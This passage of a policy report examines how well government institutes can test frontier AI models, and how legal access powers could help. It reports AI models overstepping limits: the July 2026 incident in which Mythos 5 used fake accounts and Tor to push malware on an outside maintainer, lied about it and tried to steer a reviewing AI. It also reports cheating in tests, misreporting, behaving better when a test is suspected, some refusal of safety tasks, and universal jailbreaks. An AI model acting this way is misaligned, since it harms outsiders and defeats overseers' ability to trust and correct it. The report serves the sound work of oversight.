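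Later tests of OpenAI's models found the same kind of weakness in protections against hacking. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. According to Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before that model's launch. OpenAI said it had reproduced and dealt with the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

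Testers can confirm only that a repair of this kind stops the old attack, which they do by running that attack again. OpenAI does this for Astra with what it calls regression testing, which checks the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. A pass shows that the company has fixed the known weaknesses, but not how many others remain.

### Zero Energy

AISI's strongest recent evidence of what a model can do comes from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which is a simulated network for practice attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest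 one.

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches individual computers for attacks. Each model started with a connection to the network but no passwords. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section.

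EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Zorz gives the times and costs.

| Model | Result | Median time per run | Median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved 11 of 11 completed runs; an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

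The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a shorter time, presumably that of the fastest run.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so by the same reasoning as the rule of three, its true success rate on this range is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The models also had to work out their own approach. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

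AISI had not deliberately planted a way into the network, which affects how to interpret both failures and successes. When testers plant a weakness, they know a solution exists, so a model that fails has missed something. Otherwise, a failure may mean only that the network was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became informative once the two newer models found a way in.

AISI's technical report lists several limits on the results. The simulated network had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outer computers, which made the task easier than AISI had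 intended.

Other differences from a real company may have made the task harder. Zero Energy had no real users to trick and none of the neglected old systems that build up in large organisations. AISI also thought the models might do better with improved scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding them. The test doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into 78% of hardened company networks, nor does it measure the most the model could do.

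The range also shows how much computing limits matter. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. In the 2025 experiment with scaffolds, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, about 3% of what that run used. AISI chose the earlier limit for a different set of tasks, but a tester who applied it here would probably have recorded a failure.

AISI had expected its Zero Energy range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did, according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Since expert testers can misjudge the difficulty of their own range this badly, outsiders should be cautious about any detection rate the testers claim.

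A few months before AISI's test, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model succeeded every time in the company's simulated network attacks but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. In AISI's test, the model broke into a hardened network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Both results may be right, because Irregular's targets may have been better protected than Zero Energy. But a customer would have been wrong to take Irregular's finding as proof that the model couldn't break into hardened networks.

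AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The results are therefore strong evidence of what the models could do for someone who stole the weights or got past the safeguards, but very little evidence of what an ordinary customer could make them do.

### Is the released model the one they tested?

A test result applies only to the configuration that the testers used, which includes the checkpoint, the scaffold and other tools, the filters, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation). The developer can change any of these after the test, even after release, without changing the product's name.

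Test results for Claude Mythos Preview show how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while the earlier one completed it in three of ten. This difference could easily be luck, since a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. A clearer difference is that the new checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in three of ten attempts. A government that had tested only the earlier checkpoint would have had no proof that Mythos Preview could do this.

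Safeguards can differ even between two customers who use the same model on the same day. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. A tester might therefore find the safeguards stronger or weaker than most customers would, depending on how OpenAI rates the tester's account. An institute would need both trusted and higher-risk accounts to test the product fully.

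After AISI found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. AISI wanted to check the final version but couldn't because of a configuration issue, which The Decoder says was in the deployed version. As a result, AISI couldn't confirm how well the repairs worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers the same tests, which ranked GPT-5.5 among the strongest models AISI had tested for hacking, a result that didn't depend on the repairs.

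The most direct way to check a model's identity is to compare the weights. The developer would give the institute a hash of the tested weights, which is a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. At release, an inspector with access to the servers could calculate the hash again, or secure hardware could produce a signed record of the file it had loaded. The inspector wouldn't need to copy the weights, so the risk of theft would be small.

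This method has two practical problems. Developers often compress weights so that a model costs less to run, which changes the hash even if the model's abilities stay almost the same. Matching weights also don't show that the filters or the system prompt are unchanged, so testers would have to check those separately.

Testers can also compare the two versions from the outside, by sending the same requests before and after release and comparing the answers. A clear difference proves that something has changed, but similar answers only suggest that nothing has. With ten attempts per version, a gap between scores of 30% and 60% can be luck, as with the two Mythos checkpoints, but with 100 attempts per version it almost certainly isn't. Access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each word would make the comparison much more sensitive. Testers would also have to use harmless tasks,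 or get the safeguards switched off on the released version as well. Otherwise they would mostly measure the effect of the filters.

It is unclear whether AISI or CAISI routinely makes such a check. With GPT-5.5, AISI tried to verify one set of final safeguards, which is only part of such a check. AISI says it gets access to checkpoints through an API, sometimes before release or with safeguards that differ from the public version's. Testers can't calculate a hash through an API, so they would have to compare answers or rely on the developer's word.

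Open-weight models are easier to check because the published file can't change afterwards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Once the weights were public, they could repeat their tests without asking Moonshot for anything.

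### Which company claims can a test settle?

The table sorts some actual and typical claims. "Confirmable" means a good test could show that the claim is true of the version tested. "Refutable only" means a test could prove the claim false, but finding no evidence against it would only make the claim more likely. "Untestable" means no test before release could settle the claim.

| Company claim | What a test can do | What testers would need |
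|---|---|---|
| The model can break into a hardened test network | Confirmable | One success, with a check for cheating |
| Astra refuses 91.5% of OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks | Confirmable | The same requests, model version and settings |
| Astra is more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol | Confirmable for the kinds of attack tried | Equally skilled attackers with equal time and access to both models |
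| OpenAI has blocked the specific attacks that AISI reported on GPT-5.6 | Confirmable | The same attacks, run again on the released product |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights | Confirmable with inspection, otherwise refutable only | Hashes from both sets of servers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol is below OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | Refutable only | Safeguards off, strong tools, large computing budgets and hardened targets |
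| Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon | Refutable only | Safeguards off, specialist testers and long human trials |
| The safeguards have no universal jailbreak | Refutable only | Skilled attackers with plenty of time |
| The public product behaves just like the version that the institute tested | Refutable only | The same requests, sent to both versions many times |
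| The safeguards will withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet | Untestable | Nothing available before release |
| No future tool or further training will give the model a dangerous ability | Untestable | Nothing available before release |
| The safeguards will deter most criminals from trying | Untestable | Evidence from real use after release |

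## What can the tests confirm about how a model behaves outside the test?

Tests can prove that a model sometimes lies, breaks rules or attacks strangers, but they can't confirm that it will behave well in ordinary use. Good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere only if the model treats the two situations alike, and the newest models often recognise that they are probably being tested. Testing a model also can't confirm developers' claims about their own conduct, such as how they protect their weights.

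### Ability and behaviour

Tests can confirm that an AI model has a skill, but they reveal much less about how it will behave outside the test. Similarly, a driving examiner can find out whether a candidate is able to park, but learns much less about whether the same person will speed on an empty road at night, because the candidate knows the examiner is watching. A model that breaks into a test network has the skill to do so, whether or not it detected the test, but a model that obeys every rule may be doing so because it detected the test.

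Claims that a model is honest or obedient are claims about its alignment, which AISI defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model" to date, but Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the company also said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Both statements can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. So even strong evidence that a model is aligned doesn't establish that it is safe to deploy.

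AISI has tried to make its behavioural tests hard to tell apart from real work. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5). Each model acted as a coding assistant inside a simulated AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. None sabotaged the research, although Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused certain safety tasks.

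To check whether the simulation was convincing, AISI took tasks its staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and reran them in the simulator. The models couldn't reliably tell the reruns from the originals. But when asked, they could reliably tell AISI's alignment tests from ordinary work. The simulated office was realistic enough, but the task revealed that it was a test. That is hard to fix, because ordinary work rarely gives a model an obvious chance to sabotage safety research. AISI also warned that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that would attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success.

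### Evaluation awareness

"Evaluation awareness" is researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that frontier models can distinguish records of tests from records of realistic use. It has since become a practical problem for testers. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because of it, and a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of AISI's cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

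The 96% figure makes good results from Mythos 5.2 much less informative, though it isn't evidence that the model was hiding anything. A model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it is in one, and a model that suspects a test may still act as it would anywhere else. But suppose, as a made-up example, that a model breaks a certain rule in 10% of tasks when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see the rule broken in only 0.4% of runs, or about one in 250. After 100 runs, there is a two-thirds chance that they have seen no violations. They would then use the rule of three to put the failure rate below 3%, when the model would fail in 10% of tasks in ordinary use where it suspects nothing.

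There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested or monitored. OpenAI found that its AI agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know that a monitor is watching, according to 凤凰网科技. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes an experiment that gave two publicly available Claude models a task with an obvious but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when one line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but the experiment was a couple of days' work on one unusual task, and peralice called the findings very tentative.

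Testers can't remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested by telling it that it is in real use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told this in the system prompt still put the probability that they were being evaluated at between 15% and 55%. With no system prompt, they were about as suspicious or more so.

AISI's researchers distinguish two kinds of suspicion that distort results in opposite directions. A model may behave better than it would in use if it suspects it is in an alignment test, but worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and concludes that nobody can get hurt.

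### Five models that cheated

Evaluation awareness hasn't stopped models from misbehaving where testers can see it. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on models that had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated network. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules. Without being prompted to cheat, the models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers that were not the target, and probed the test software in case it leaked the answer.

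All five models tried to cheat in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher, since AISI used a language model to search the records and expected it to miss some cases. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will be more obedient.

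In the same study, AISI also tested two convenient ways of checking a model's honesty. When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the models' reasoning helped only partly, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

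These results show that the five models don't reliably follow rules, but the rates don't carry over to ordinary work, because a hacking challenge, unlike a request to summarise a report, rewards a model for finding unexpected ways around obstacles. The study also shows how cheating can take up a tester's time. AISI manually reviews the records behind its published ability tests to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores, and it notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

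### The incident of July 2026

A few days after AISI published the study, models in another of its hacking tests began to act against real people. AISI was using seven models to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, with Claude Mythos 5 in 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. The models had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

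XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reconstructs the worst run. After trying the permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 concluded that the target network got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and looked for a way in through the site. It chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It used proxy services and Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get past GitHub's sign-up checks and create an account. It then proposed adding malicious code to the project and emailed the maintainer to urge approval.

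Sinan Can Demir, an outsider who had looked at the proposal, warned the maintainer that it contained malware. SC Media reports that the agent tried to discredit Demir with a second fake account. It also passed off the problems in its code as an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct them while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the change, and the agent kept going until it reached its token limit.

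Anthropic also examined eight other runs. In six of them, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer running the evaluation. In five, it tried to plant instructions to steer an AI that it expected to review its code. AISI listed 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that they caused no real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

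The press correctly reported that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Anthropic gives the same figure, and it fits AISI's count of ten runs in all, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol's. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used this material, so the figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5 decided nine separate times to attack outsiders.

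AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. In some runs, faulty instructions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution, which made the task look impossible. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with these instructions. The law firm Pinsent Masons's summary of the technical report notes that AISI also hadn't told the agents what they weren't allowed to do on the internet. But the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

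AISI stressed that the public can't buy these models in the configuration it tested. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5, because its selected customers already had a version with fewer safeguards than the public one.

### The pause, the new controls and the loss of realism

In July, AISI relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm on the 28th, three days after the first of the actions. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour and then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In August, according to iTnews, it scanned about 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time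 monitoring of tests, and reassessed how it designs them.

Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Restricting access protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic. Real attackers can download tools and look things up, so a model without the internet may appear less capable than it is. Testers also can't see whether a model would attack people outside the test if it can't reach them.

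AISI addressed the second problem by simulating the outside world. Before GPT-6 Astra's release in September, AISI tested it with Petri, a tool in which another language model invents the response to every command. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Nobody could get hurt in the simulations, but in 89% of runs Astra's reasoning stated that the responses were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer than 10% for the other models.

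This makes Astra's result hard to use as evidence either way. The model might have behaved better if it had thought the victims were real, but in July Mythos 5 called real people "personas" and attacked them. The simulated attacks were also outside Astra's instructions, whether or not it thought anyone could get hurt. One compromise is to connect a real test network to a short list of approved websites. A model would probably be less suspicious of this than of an invented internet, since many companies restrict their networks in the same way, but this test can't show what it would do with unrestricted access.

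### Do Anthropic's newer models behave better?

AISI and Anthropic agreed on most of the facts in their October analyses of the July incident. AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), began with a replay of the attack. An agent on a long task periodically writes itself a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would do harm.

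After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but even with 16 additions it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the attack from its middle or later stages, Mythos 5 stopped of its own accord in 2% of continuations, and that in a separate test it stopped in 5% when researchers added evidence that its targets were real.

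Six of the seven models in AISI's replays frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that doing so would harm real people. Questioning a model therefore gives its developer only weak evidence that the model behaves well.

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges with opportunities to attack outsiders. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs where it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

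| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
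| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5. OpenAI's results worsened, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for Astra. GPT-5.5's 0% isn't very reassuring, since the model held back mostly because the attack looked impractical. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead.

Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to its improved results, but AISI's researchers could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked about it afterwards. The newer Anthropic models showed much more suspicion. Training and suspicion both changed between the older and newer models, so either could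 explain the fall from 60% to almost zero.

The reasons in the table give some support to Anthropic's explanation. Mythos 5 mostly held back when an attack looked impractical, while its successors mostly held back because an attack was wrong or out of scope. But a model that suspects its alignment is being tested also has strong reason to write that an attack is wrong or out of scope.

Mythos 5.1's results in the replays are evidence that training alone doesn't explain its low attack rate in the 100 new scenarios. It tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of those scenarios, but it was among the models that frequently continued the attack in the replays. If training had taught it to respect the limits of a task in general, it should have stopped in the replays too. The replays came from a real incident and may have looked less like a test, which would fit AISI's explanation. They also started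 with an attack already under way, and a model may continue an attack more readily than it would start one. On this evidence, training probably helped, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

### What access could settle the dispute

AISI had a lot of access for this investigation. It could see the models' full reasoning, including GPT-5.5's, which it had lacked for the July study. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the complete records of the incident, while a larger group worked from redacted versions. AISI has also shared the records with METR for an independent review. But AISI lacked three other kinds of evidence.

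Järviniemi and colleagues write that their evidence about causes is relatively indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the models. Training records would show what the company changed between Mythos 5 and its successors, and whether it had trained them on scenarios like AISI's. Anthropic could provide even better evidence by training two copies of a model that differed only in the new alignment training, and letting AISI test both. If the copies were equally suspicious but one attacked much less, the difference would be due to the training.

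The second is access to the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who changed a model's activations so that it behaved more as it would in ordinary use. AISI could do the same to Mythos 5.1 and rerun the 100 scenarios. If the attack rate stayed near zero with the suspicion suppressed, training would be the better explanation for the improvement, while a rise to 60% would favour suspicion. A rate of 20% would suggest that training accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. The change might also damage the model's judgement or leave some of its suspicion in place. Making random changes of the same size to another copy would help to check for such damage.

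Anthropic already uses related tools. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results in the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the records from an automated audit, readings of the model's activations linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, for better or worse. Readers would need that estimate to know how far to discount the test results, and outside testers can't readily produce it without access to the activations.

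Logs of real use are the third and most direct kind of evidence, because a model is less likely to treat a customer's task as a test. A developer could compare how often its old and new models broke rules on similar work. Logs can also reveal events that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems during hacking tests. The company's first search covered about 141,000 records and found three. The fourth turned up in August, while Anthropic was assembling records to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records from its tests, its training and other internal work, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

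Logs also have limits. They contain customers' private information, and ordinary tasks may rarely give a model an incentive to misbehave. A monitor can also misread them. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of its own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI has warned that newer models are getting harder to monitor.

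Behaviour test results, like ability test results, apply only to the configuration tested. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that the same scaffold raised one model to the top score on a measure and left another's score unchanged. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release remains necessary but can't be the main means of control. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and renewing permission for their use as evidence comes in.

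### Claims about the company

Some of the claims that matter most to governments are about the developer. Testing a model cannot confirm four kinds of these claims, however good the tester's access to the model.

A developer may say that it removed instructions for making biological weapons from the training data. If the model recites such a document word for word, the claim is almost certainly false. If it doesn't, that doesn't confirm the claim, because models can't recite most of what they train on. To check the claim, testers need access to the training data, or at least to the filters and a sample of what they let through.

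A model's answers do not show who could copy its weights, because even a model that behaves perfectly can be stored on a badly protected server. To assess security, an inspector would need to examine the company's systems, interview the staff who run them and try to break in.

Only a company's own records can show how it uses an unreleased model. Outsiders also can't see errors in the company's setup. No test of Claude would have revealed the setup mistake in the four Anthropic incidents, which connected it to the open internet even though its instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

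A developer may say that it ran every test its safety policy requires before it started using a model internally. A tester can repeat the tests, but can't tell from the model when the company ran them, who saw the results or whether managers overruled a warning. To check these things, the tester needs dated records and interviews, like those METR had for its work at Anthropic.

Developers' own safety arguments depend heavily on claims of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, draws on how people use the models, experience with earlier models, and monitoring of the training process and its data. An outside tester with only the model could check the parts of the argument about the model's abilities, but would have to take most of the rest on trust.

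AISI has recognised that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to help developers agree on good practice, which could later inform formal standards, but said AISI was not trying to impose requirements. Agreed standards would make it easier to judge a company's conduct, but AISI would still need access to its internal operations to find out whether it follows them.

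## Would legal powers or other routes to access end the dependence?

A law can penalize developers for refusing access. But testers would still need the developer's engineers to help them get the best performance from a model, and testers outside the United States would still need the US government not to object. The European Union already has such a law but has apparently not yet used it to test a model. Institutes can also test released and open-weight models without permission, but no earlier than anyone else can.

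### What the European Union can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The Commission can test models as part of an investigation, but it isn't entitled to access every new model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office must first consult a board of member states. It can then evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after its panel of scientists raises an alert. The request for access must include the Commission's reasons, a deadline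 and the fines for refusing.

Once the European Commission has a reason, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which deals with the usage caps that slow testers elsewhere. It can also order the developer to stop logging its testers' work, which keeps the test questions secret. OpenAI and Anthropic described no access this deep in their accounts of working with AISI and CAISI.

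The largest gap is before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to Stan's article, the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer could argue that the Act doesn't yet cover them. The Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the European market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. But it would need evidence for such an order, and the most obvious way to get it is to test the model.

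### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has begun by requesting information from providers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

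In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. If they are right, the Commission has little power over a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which is when Claude Mythos Preview behaved worst.

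Four months is too short to call the powers a failure. They may work without being formally used, since a developer that knows the Commission can demand its weights has a reason to answer questions properly. But the procedure is slow by the industry's standards. Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, so a fine for withholding a model might arrive when the model is already out of date. The maximum fine is only about eleven days' worth of sales, which a developer might prefer to a month's delay, though losing the European market would hurt it far more.

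### Britain's missing law

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim more cautiously that July in the King's Speech, which sets out plans for legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but Parliament has passed no such law.

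Kyle's plan to make the voluntary agreements legally binding would have reduced AISI's dependence on developers less than it seemed to. The Bletchley and Seoul texts, and the memoranda Britain has signed since, don't oblige a company to supply any particular model, so a court would have had little to enforce. A useful law would have to specify which models AISI receives, how early, and with which safeguards switched off.

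The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a private member's bill that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors, as Jones reports. Monitoring would probably require some power to inspect models. But private member's bills rarely become law without government support, and most of the models AISI worries about come from American companies.

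### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. On access, they differ mainly in who would examine the model.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | When |
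|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Not a condition of federal approval, since there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release, which requires approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Before the company uses the model internally or releases it |

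The SAFE AI Act would remove the most dependence. It would give government staff a legal place inside the companies and would cover internal use, which the announced voluntary agreements don't mention. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said the aim was that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise". However, as Hashim and colleagues point out, most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and its sponsors were still asking for comments on the text when they released an outline in November.

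The other two proposals would move part of the dependence to private verifiers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the July version, in which a Commerce Department official would license and oversee the verifiers. In the version summarised by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, each very large developer would choose and hire a licensed verifier and let it see the company's operations. This rule would have covered only the handful of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years.

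A verifier that the developer can replace has a reason to please the developer, much as a tester does under voluntary access. Licensing helps because the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use would have less reason to please developers, since their contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers' money.

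Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, prefers a competitive market of verifiers to detailed rules, because the technology changes faster than any law. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he said that verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, accepts either verifiers or CAISI to check models before launch.

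A legal right to test models does little for an institute that can't test them on time. One developer has proposed compulsory CAISI evaluations that would let companies release a model if its evaluation ran late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an understaffed CAISI would miss its deadlines, so the requirement would have little effect. The paper also suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

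The US government can already stop a model without any of these proposals. In June it used export controls against Claude Fable 5. The Institute for Law & AI describes this as, in practice, an order to withdraw the model from the public. But export restrictions don't give testers access to a model, and help them only indirectly, by giving developers a reason to cooperate.

### Compelling a company based abroad

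If a developer keeps all its staff and servers in the United States and sells to Europeans over the internet, European officials can't enter its offices or seize its computers. The AI Act therefore requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, with some exceptions for open-source models, and Article 92 places the duty to provide access on that representative as well. But the representative may hold only documents while the weights stay in the United States, so the EU has to rely on the threat to the company's European sales.

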